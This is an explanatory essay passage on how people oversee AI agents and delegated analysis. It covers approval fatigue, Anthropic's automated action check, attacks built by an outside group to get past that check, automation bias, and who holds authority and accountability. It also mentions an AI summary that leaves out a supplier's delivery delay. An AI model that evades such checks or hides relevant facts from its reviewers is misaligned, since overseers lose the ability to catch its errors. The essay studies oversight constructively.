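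The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who didn't. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, and even 17 per cent is poor.

These results cast doubt on the short rule's assumption that asking a question prevents the mistake. If one command in a thousand would lose a developer an hour, approval requests that caught every bad command would save an average of 3.6 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read one. If people catch only 13.6 per cent of the bad commands, each request saves half a second. Asking about every command isn't worthwhile at these odds. It could be worthwhile to ask about the few commands that might destroy a company's database, and people might read those requests more carefully if they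 were rare.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests switched off. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent has less reason to ask in a sandbox because its mistakes do less harm.

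In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

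The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. After improvements, the check still missed 7 per cent of the attacks that Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, designed to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The company benefits commercially when its agent can run for longer, so independent tests comparing the check with human review would be valuable.

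The change might make little difference to a purchasing manager, since she wouldn't learn from either the requests or the check that the assistant had left out a 32-day delay.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code from before the automated check became the default, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for the experienced users.

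One interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, reporting that they give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still passed without one.

The two rates can't show whether supervision increased or decreased overall, because one counts sessions and the other counts turns. An interruption is better evidence that somebody was watching than an approval, which may be a reflex. But people interrupt for many reasons, including to add something they forgot. When nobody interrupts, the user may have watched closely and been satisfied, or may not have been watching.

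Experience may not have caused the change either. Anthropic notes that approval was the default setting, so some people may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. People who didn't trust the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

An interruption, unlike an approval request, works only if the user reacts in time. That is enough for an analysis that takes 20 minutes and changes nothing outside its own folder, but a command that deletes a folder in a second needs either prior approval or a technical barrier.

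Some companies have moved the review to the end of the work. One Adobe team lets agents build and check pricing and promotional pages without step-by-step approval, and its engineers then review the finished changes. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight and return finished code for review in the morning. Reviewing finished work is much closer to keeping the final decision than approving 200 commands would be. It also concentrates the checking in one place, and there is more to check. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted the automated check submit about 25 per cent more code changes.

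## Whether the last word gives real control

An engineer who reviews an agent's finished work in the morning can reject all of it, but she may not control the result. Economists have studied this problem in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Top executives, for example, have formal authority over their company's divisions but often rubber-stamp the projects they propose.

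Real authority depends on information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to assess several possible projects. The superior can always overrule the subordinate. If she learns enough to compare the projects herself, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing without that knowledge would probably be worse. In that case, the subordinate has real authority.

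An example with invented numbers applies this to an AI system. Suppose the best supplier is worth €100,000 to a purchasing manager, while the system's proposals are worth €80,000 to her on average because it measures punctuality in a way that doesn't quite suit her business. If she has time to study the deliveries herself in one case out of five, she has real authority only in that one. Studying a case gains her €20,000 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs her less than that. With a better system, whose proposals are worth €95,000, the gain falls to €5,000. Approving without looking may then be sensible, but it leaves her with less and less of the knowledge she would need to disagree.

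A manager who sees only an AI's summary is like the uninformed superior. She can reject the ranking of suppliers but has no basis for a different one, and the summary may omit choices made in the analysis. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with too many decisions to make loses effective control and approves many projects that aren't in her interest. Urgent decisions also shift real authority to the subordinate, because the superior has less time to investigate.

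Omissions are especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. In each of the seven errors they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. These reviewers were AI systems, but a person who reads only a summary has the same difficulty, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

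### What automation does to the person in charge

The main finding of a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 human factors experiments was that more automation helps while it works and does more damage when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as higher if it did more within one stage of a task or took over later stages. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), and call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

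| Outcome | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | −0.34 |

The result for workload just missed statistical significance. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between this awareness and better performance.

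The trade-off was sharper where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People coped much better with a breakdown if they had been choosing the actions themselves. This is the best support that human factors research offers for delegating the analysis and keeping the decision. However, the −0.90 is based on very little data, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

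In these experiments, the automation stopped and people had to take over by hand. Such breakdowns are also not the main danger in office work, where an AI system that misreads the sale of a warehouse still delivers a report that looks like all the others. The results for awareness are more relevant, because they include cases in which people followed wrong advice without noticing. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

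*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a separate experiment on weapons control with nearly the same division of labour. A computer located and identified the target, while a person kept final control over firing. People in this arrangement responded faster in a monitoring task than people under full automation.

These findings may not apply to experienced professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning note that most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. They found little sign of the trade-off in the few studies with professionals or military personnel. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report on licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power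 plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and their workload and performance after a failure did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the software guiding the crews kept working. In the awareness test, crews reported which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the crews' ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

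The objection about the valve is the most important one for delegated analysis, because a credit analyst needs to know what happens when the software's estimate is wrong, and the simulator study didn't test that. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that laboratory experiments on students are a poor guide to her work. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the question as open for complex workplaces.

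### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can make a result worse as well as better. Suppose that a share *e* of the AI's results are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong results and overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. If every error she catches becomes a correct result, and every correct result she overturns becomes a wrong one, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

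The errors left after review are those the reviewer misses and those she introduces. The table applies this to 1,000 results from an AI system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, with a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors.

| | She overturns 2% of correct results | She overturns 3% of correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors she catches | 20 | 20 |
| Errors she introduces | 19 | 28.5 |
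| Errors after review | 49 | 58.5 |
| Final error rate | 4.9% | 5.85% |

At 2 per cent, her review of 1,000 results removes only one error, and at 3 per cent the company would have been better off without it.

If an AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a reviewer overturns a fraction *c* of its wrong results and a fraction *f* of its correct ones, her review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that she catches more errors than she introduces. Equivalently, *c*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. At 5 per cent she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 1 per cent more than 99 times. If the AI improves, a reviewer who made the results better last year can therefore make them worse this year, even if her own work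 hasn't changed.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a person who works with an AI more accurate than she is and never changes an answer on which the two agree. They prove that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone if and only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrides the AI.

They applied their theory to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The combination was more accurate than both the clinicians and the AI in only three. The counts from two of the studies give these rates:

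| | Knee scans | Videos of the bowel |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Clinicians' error rate before seeing the AI's diagnosis | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| Share of the AI's errors caught | 66% | 42% |
| Share of the AI's correct diagnoses overturned | 20% | 5.5% |
| Final error rate | 22.7% | 19.8% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught far more of the AI's errors than the specialists who watched the videos. But they also overturned a fifth of its correct diagnoses, so their final decisions were worse than the AI's. A company that judged reviewers only by how many errors they caught would have wrongly picked the radiologists.

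Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. The knee-scan results suggest that the radiologists instead trusted the AI too little. They kept their own diagnosis 91 per cent of the time when they had been right and the AI wrong, but switched only 16 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI right. In all three successful studies, the clinicians started out slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI was more accurate.

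Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a study in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If they had overturned every rating they disagreed with, review would have helped only when the AI was wrong more than about 18.5 per cent of the time. But they often left their own ratings unchanged after spotting a problem.

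The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If granting a bad loan costs a bank ten times as much as refusing a good one, a reviewer who stops 20 bad loans and refuses 28 good ones saves the bank far more than she loses it. The formula also assumes that a reviewer replaces what she rejects, when she may only need to stop it.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) takes this second point into account. In an experiment with 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, a run counted as a success if the researcher in charge found a flaw in the design and refused to approve the study for publication. That is reasonable, because a person can stop a bad analysis without knowing how to repair it. But a researcher who rejected every study as flawed would also score perfectly. An employer who scores reviewers this way should also count the sound work they reject.

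### Why people check less than they could

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors that people catch. Professional training doesn't prevent it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in the United States over a filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in its order.

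Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the bias among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates in front of them. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right the first time accepted a wrong estimate from the AI.

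The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Time pressure didn't make the experts give up correct answers more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a result she checked with AI's help is poor evidence that she checked it well.

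People also correct an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if that meant extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Approval screens usually favour acceptance in the same way, since accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

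In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied when people examine AI's work in their own jobs by surveying 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 555 of them, or 59 per cent. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking, which would lower a 59 per cent chance to about 42 per cent. People who were more confident that they could do the task themselves, or evaluate the AI's answer, were more likely to think critically.

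The workers gave reasons for not checking the AI's answers. Of the 319 workers, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 58 found its answers hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, and 44 had too little time. A salesperson with a daily quota used AI to save time and didn't have "much room to ponder over the result". Another worker, who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns, left the checking to another part of the team.

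The survey can't show whether these people checked too little. Someone may be confident in the AI because the task is easy, in which case skipping the check is reasonable, as it is for Aghion and Tirole's superior. The workers also judged their own thinking, and Lee and colleagues counted activities such as improving a prompt as well as checking an answer. The finding about self-confidence may matter more for delegated analysis. On this evidence, people who hand over an analysis because they can't do it themselves are among the least likely to question the result.

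A plausible account of how the AI reached its answer can also lead people to trust a wrong one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that browses the web. In the first, 12 people used the agent for several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the second study, people judged answers the agent had already produced, and those who accepted wrong ones often said that it had followed a "reasonable" process.

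### People with AI compared with AI alone

Having a person review an AI's work is one way of combining the two. For a time, the standard reference on such combinations was a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises its findings: people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Where the AI alone was better than the people, involving them often made the result worse.

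Few of those experiments used generative AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers have since built a successor that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, and the agents will go on adding new ones. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The differences here are in standard deviations:

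| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence interval for 2026 runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the earlier figure, so the second comparison doesn't show that combinations have become worse. The comparison also rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI on its own. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Peer review takes time, so most of the experiments will have used weaker models than today's.

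Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate the analysis and keep the decision, but the researchers treat the finding as exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Dividing the work is also most likely to help if each side takes the parts it does better. Giving the decision to the person improves accuracy only if she decides better than the AI would, perhaps because she knows something that isn't in the file.

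The experiments cover many kinds of collaboration, including writing and brainstorming, so the averages are only a rough guide to how well people review an AI's work. They still give employers a reason to test the AI alone. A company that compares its staff with and without AI will usually see an improvement and may conclude that the staff's review is working, when the AI alone would have done better.

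### Remedies for weak review

**An independent first judgement.** People can form their own view before they see the AI's, which keeps it from influencing them too early but doesn't ensure that they combine the two views well. In all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians judged first, and four of the seven combinations still failed to beat the AI alone. The radiologists may even have held on to wrong diagnoses because they had already committed to them.

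This remedy also takes a lot of work. A credit analyst who reads all the accounts before looking at the AI's estimate has delegated nothing. She could do this for one file in ten, or answer just one question before looking, such as whether the sale of a warehouse counts as income. Making people wait before they see the AI's answer takes less work. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But the wait delays every result, including the correct ones.

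A reviewer can check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when a company can stop reviewing a type of task. A company that can tolerate an error rate of *q* needs about 3/*q* checks in a row without an error, or about 150 checks for a rate of 2 per cent. In the paper's own test, reviewers found no errors in 140 briefs, which put the rate below 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, although the briefs weren't fully independent of each other.

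The rule assumes that each check would find an error if there was one. If the checks catch only 40 per cent of errors, 140 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 5.3 per cent. A company should therefore give the sample to its best reviewers and plant a few known errors in it to see how many they find.

Sampling measures the error rate but doesn't correct the results that nobody checks. It can still find problems that an automated check would miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 27 jurisdictions.

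If the AI can indicate which results are doubtful, reviewers can concentrate on those. Suppose it marks 200 of the 1,000 results as uncertain, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and overturns 2 per cent of correct results would correct 16 errors in this group and introduce about three. Reading these 200 results would therefore reduce the total by about 13 errors, compared with one if she read all 1,000. The other ten errors would get no review, which is a reason to sample the unmarked results too.

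This works only if the warnings are accurate. *Counting the Bandages* compared reviews that began with the true error rate of 30 per cent with reviews that began with a false rate of 3 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews with the false rate, but looked something up in every review with the true rate. Across the whole experiment, whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, the reviewer also corrected it, so the failures came from not looking up such a line.

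Showing people more about the AI's work can have a similar drawback. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

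**Time and access to the evidence.** The pathology experiment suggests that haste makes the errors people accept more serious. More time helps most when reviewers have something to check the result against. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a study of legal files in which an AI assistant cited the passages that supported its findings. People with the assistant were faster than people without it and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They could compare each finding with the document, which a manager with only a summary can't do. Because the study compared them with unaided people, it shows that AI improved their review but not whether they improved the AI's work.

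People may also become better reviewers if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combining feedback on outcomes with explanations from the AI was promising. A weather forecaster gets this feedback the next day, but a credit analyst may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether a borrower she refused would have repaid. Old files with known outcomes can fill part of that gap.

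All of these remedies use up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. An employer that can't spare the time would do better to review a few results properly than to have somebody sign all of them.

### Reasons to keep the last word that don't depend on accuracy

The arithmetic so far assumes that each result is right or wrong regardless of who judges it, but in many decisions the right choice depends partly on the preferences of the person deciding. If a purchasing manager passes over the top-ranked supplier because she would rather buy from a local firm, she hasn't made an error, because her preferences help determine which supplier is better. Those preferences may also change as she learns what is available. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people revise their idea of a correct answer while the agent was working, and they conclude that review will probably remain critical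 even as models improve.

Final authority can also be a matter of legitimacy, meaning that the person who decides has a recognised right to decide. Residents may want their elected council to set the town's budget even if software would allocate the money more efficiently, because they can question the councillors and vote them out. A patient may want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Rosbach and colleagues favour AI as decision support in medicine partly because the professional then keeps ultimate responsibility. In some fields the law also requires human oversight.

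These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but human review can still add errors. With the less careful reviewer in the first example, the final error rate rises from 5 to 5.85 per cent, or 8.5 extra mistakes in every 1,000 results. People might accept that increase for decisions about releasing prisoners but not for reading invoices. An organisation that keeps human approval for the sake of legitimacy should measure how many errors it adds and say openly that legitimacy is the reason, instead of presenting the approval as a safeguard against errors.

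The argument from legitimacy also requires more than formal approval. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can reverse a decision, even if she seldom does, and this power is useful when new information arrives. But the people affected by a decision want somebody to have considered their case. If a borrower asks why the bank turned him down, an analyst who has seen only the AI's summary can do little more than read it to him.

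## Who holds authority and who answers for the result

In a company, one person may buy an AI system, another may decide what it can do without approval, and a third may use it and handle complaints when something goes wrong. A borrower who asks why a bank turned him down, for example, usually speaks to somebody who did not choose the bank's software. Developers who feel accountable for a task are less willing to let AI produce the work, but their preference matters only if their employer asks about it.

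### Assistant, arbiter and manager

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used an AI system in their jobs: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work the software scheduled or steered. Each worker demonstrated the system during an interview of about 90 minutes. The researchers compared who made the important decision (authority) with who had to explain it or bear its consequences (accountability). They found three roles for AI.

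| | Assistant | Arbiter | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI does** | Suggests diagnoses and flags anomalies | Approves or refuses loans | Assigns work, or makes the recommendation people are expected to follow |
| **Who decides** | The worker | The AI | The AI, unless the worker departs from its output |
| **Who is accountable** | The worker | The worker, to the customer | The worker, especially for departing from the output |
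| **What explanations are for** | Checking the AI against one's own reasoning | Telling the customer why, and what to do next | Challenging patterns over time |
| **What control means** | Fitting the AI's support to one's expertise | Adding context and repairing a case | Challenging the rules and the use of data |

The assistant role, which the researchers found in healthcare, comes closest to delegating the analysis and keeping the decision. One radiologist said of his profession, "We make the final call". He wanted the software to warn him when its reading was less reliable because the scan was of poor quality or didn't match the data the software had learned from. Such a warning is more useful to him than a general confidence score because it shows him which scans to read more carefully.

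Experienced doctors wanted a brief signal that supported or challenged their own judgement, while trainees needed the reasoning spelled out so they could learn from it. The systems gave both groups the same explanation. One physician found such tools too opaque to learn from during her training and started using them only after she had learned to judge cases by other means. A hospital that introduces the software earlier in training may end up with doctors who make the final decision without having developed the judgement it requires.

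In the banks, the software approved or refused each loan, and the staff told the customer the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He had to tell the other that he didn't know why.

Such workers remain accountable for outcomes although some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. Lee and colleagues call the workers explainers-of-record and the mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry. Bankers sometimes had good reason to think the software was wrong. Two of them described bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, which in their experience were poor predictors of whether the customer would repay. The bankers had few ways to record this in the software or change the result.

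In *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), the same 16 workers used a set of cards to design the explanations they wanted. The finance workers designed theirs for customers, and included what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. A banker could then tell a customer that the bank would have approved the loan with €5,000 less debt. This would make the conversation easier, but the banker would still need the authority to reopen the case to help a customer whose bankruptcy the software had misjudged.

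### When disagreeing needs a defence

The manager role covers two different situations. Software allocated shifts, stations or resources for a supply chain analyst and two crew members at a multinational chain. It made recommendations to a recruiting director and a marketing manager, who could reject them. Lee and colleagues put the recommendations in the same category as the schedules because the employer expected people to follow the recommendations and justify any departure from them.

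The recruiting director's case matters most for anyone who wants to keep the final decision, because he formally had it. But once the AI has made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model approves proposals because she lacks the information to judge them, whereas a recruiter might have all the information he needs and still approve the AI's choice because disagreeing is risky.

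An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a recruiter must choose between two applicants, one of whom would do well in the job and the other badly. A bad hire loses him ten points of standing with his colleagues if he overruled the AI, but only two if he followed it. To protect his standing, he should overrule the AI only when he is more than 83 per cent sure that it is wrong. If he lost the same standing either way, 50 per cent would be enough. He will therefore seldom overrule the AI, even though his employer still gives him the final decision.

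Whether an AI acts as an assistant or a manager depends on the employer as much as on the software. If a hospital began to require a written justification whenever a radiologist disagreed with its AI assistant, the AI would become a manager even though the program hadn't changed. An employer that wants people to use their judgement should ask them to justify a sample of their decisions to accept the AI's recommendations, as well as their decisions to reject them.

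For schedules, an individual right to refuse may be the wrong kind of control. The supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else". Crew members had a different concern. One wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar, and whether the software had judged that colleague faster or better. An explanation of a single shift wouldn't have shown him whether the pattern was fair. He would have needed to see the criteria and several weeks of assignments, and to have a way to object.

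The software had also replaced many of the conversations in which crew members used to ask for exceptions and learn the job. Someone came once a week to check that the crew was following it. According to one crew member, they complied for a while after being told off and then went back to doing what they liked. The company had formal authority over the schedule, but in practice its workers had some control over what happened, at least between inspections.

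The three roles are a useful way to think about a workplace, but the evidence for them is thin. Sixteen people are too few to show how common each role is. Almost every role comes from a single field, so some differences may reflect the habits of hospitals and banks rather than who holds authority. Doctors, for example, would probably expect to make the final decision whatever the software did. The researchers did not speak to customers, patients, software designers or the people who had decided to introduce the systems. The interviews took place before mid-2024, so they cover scheduling and underwriting software rather than today's AI agents.

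### Software that gives the instructions

The software makes the decision and the crew members do the physical work, which is the reverse of what many workers say they want. A German survey, DiWaBe, offers some evidence of how often this happens. In 2019 its interviewers telephoned more than 8,000 employees of about 2,000 companies. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 6,153 of them in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*.

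Survey respondents rated how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next work step, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The average was 2.28 for information and communication technology, such as office software, and 2.24 for machines, both between "rarely" and "sometimes". People without qualifications reported more frequent instructions from information and communication technology (2.57) than people with a university degree (2.11).

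Niehaus and colleagues then estimated how these instructions related to working conditions and signs of burnout. In the table, −0.147 means that when instructions were one standard deviation more frequent, freedom to organise one's work was 0.147 standard deviations lower. Results in brackets are not statistically significant.

| | Instructions from office technology | Instructions from machines |
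|---|---|---|
| Freedom to organise one's own work | −0.147 | −0.055 |
| Choice between ways of doing a task | −0.125 | −0.068 |
| Influence over working speed | −0.101 | −0.090 |
| Influence over the amount of work | −0.058 | −0.058 |
| Repetition of the same steps | +0.179 | +0.187 |
| Information overload | (−0.004) | +0.131 |
| Physical exhaustion | (+0.025) | +0.101 |
| Feeling drained | (+0.017) | +0.071 |
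| Emotional exhaustion | (−0.017) | (−0.036) |

People who received more instructions had less say over their work on every measure. Those who worked with machines were also more physically exhausted and felt more drained, but the survey found no such link for office technology. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that office workers may start with enough control to lose some without harm, but the survey didn't test this.

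They conclude that a substantial part of automation happens at the decision stage while people still carry out the actions, contrary to the models under which people should make the decisions. The data support this only loosely. An average between "rarely" and "sometimes" suggests that many workers get few instructions from technology. An instruction also isn't always a machine's decision, since software may pass on a supervisor's plan. The question didn't cover who had made the plan or whether the worker could refuse.

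The links are also weak, and they may run in either direction. Repetitive jobs are easier to automate, so employers may have introduced the software where work was already repetitive. Only about 16 per cent of the people contacted took part, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for some of the imbalance in who responded. Much of the technology was not AI, and the survey predates ChatGPT by three years.

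Automating decisions does not always reduce people's freedom. Niehaus and colleagues cite a study of one organisation by Fréour and colleagues, in which workers felt more autonomous when technology chose the actions in tasks that needed little expertise, and had more time for work they found worthwhile. An accountant may be glad to have software decide which invoice to process next, but software that decides how she values a company's stock takes away part of her profession.

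Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or rating performance. A newer OECD study, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of firms in the United States used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 per cent in Japan.

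These figures are high partly because the definition is broad and includes software without AI. They measure how many firms have such tools, not how many decisions the tools make. The survey asked managers rather than the people they manage. Many managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but their concerns included unclear accountability and difficulty following the software's logic. The bankers had much the same complaints, so the problem does not only affect people at the bottom of an organisation.

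### Taking the blame for a machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having only limited control over what it does. Her influential account compares this person, who seems to be in charge, to the crumple zone of a car. The crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

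One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although their mistakes depended heavily on what the panel showed them.

Someone who signs off an AI's analysis looks responsible for its errors, even those she had no chance of finding. A company might keep a human approver mainly for this reason, because saying that an analyst approved the work is a better defence than saying that software did it.

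The interviews by Lee and colleagues support part of this argument, because the bankers had to answer for decisions they could neither explain nor change. But none of the published accounts describes a worker who took the blame for a serious failure. The bankers faced customers' frustration, which is unpleasant but different from losing a job or a licence. They could also truthfully say that the system had decided, whereas Elish's operator is worse off because other people believe she was in control.

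The doctors had real authority, so it may be fair to hold them responsible for a missed diagnosis. That would change if a hospital used the AI as a reason to double the number of scans each radiologist reads. They would still make the final decision, but with too little time to make it well.

The recruiting director's experience contrasts with Elish's argument. His colleagues demanded an explanation when he disagreed with the AI, not when he followed it. Expecting blame for the AI's mistakes gives people a reason to check its work, but expecting to defend every disagreement gives them a reason to accept it. Someone who faces both pressures is in the worst position, because she must justify overruling the AI but takes the blame for its mistakes if she follows it.

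A 2026 study of algorithmic management by Özdemir and colleagues gives Elish stronger support. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, frontline supervisors took on accountability for outcomes they could neither fully understand nor contest. The interviews can't show how often this leads to blame, because the researchers didn't follow any failures or speak to the employers who would assign blame.

A person can fairly be held responsible for an AI's mistake if she could have found and stopped it with the information, time and powers she had. A lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could have looked them up. A credit analyst who received only a summary that left out the warehouse sale could not have caught the omission, so it would be unfair to blame her. If she had the accounts and an hour to read them, she is in much the same position as the lawyer.

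An employer can bring authority and accountability together in two ways. It can give authority to the people who are accountable, for example by letting bankers attach a note about a medical bankruptcy and send the case to somebody who can change the result. Or it can make the people with authority accountable, by telling customers that software made the decision and naming the department that answers for it. The second way is more honest than having somebody sign a decision they can't change, though customers may like it less. Lee and colleagues advise employers to decide who will have authority and who will be accountable before they introduce a system. In the workplaces they studied, the worker's role often emerged only afterwards.

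### What the GDPR requires

EU law already limits how far an organisation can rely on a nominal human decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the current law as a general ban with listed exceptions, including decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

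Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The bankers in the American interviews would not meet this standard, because they could only pass on the result.

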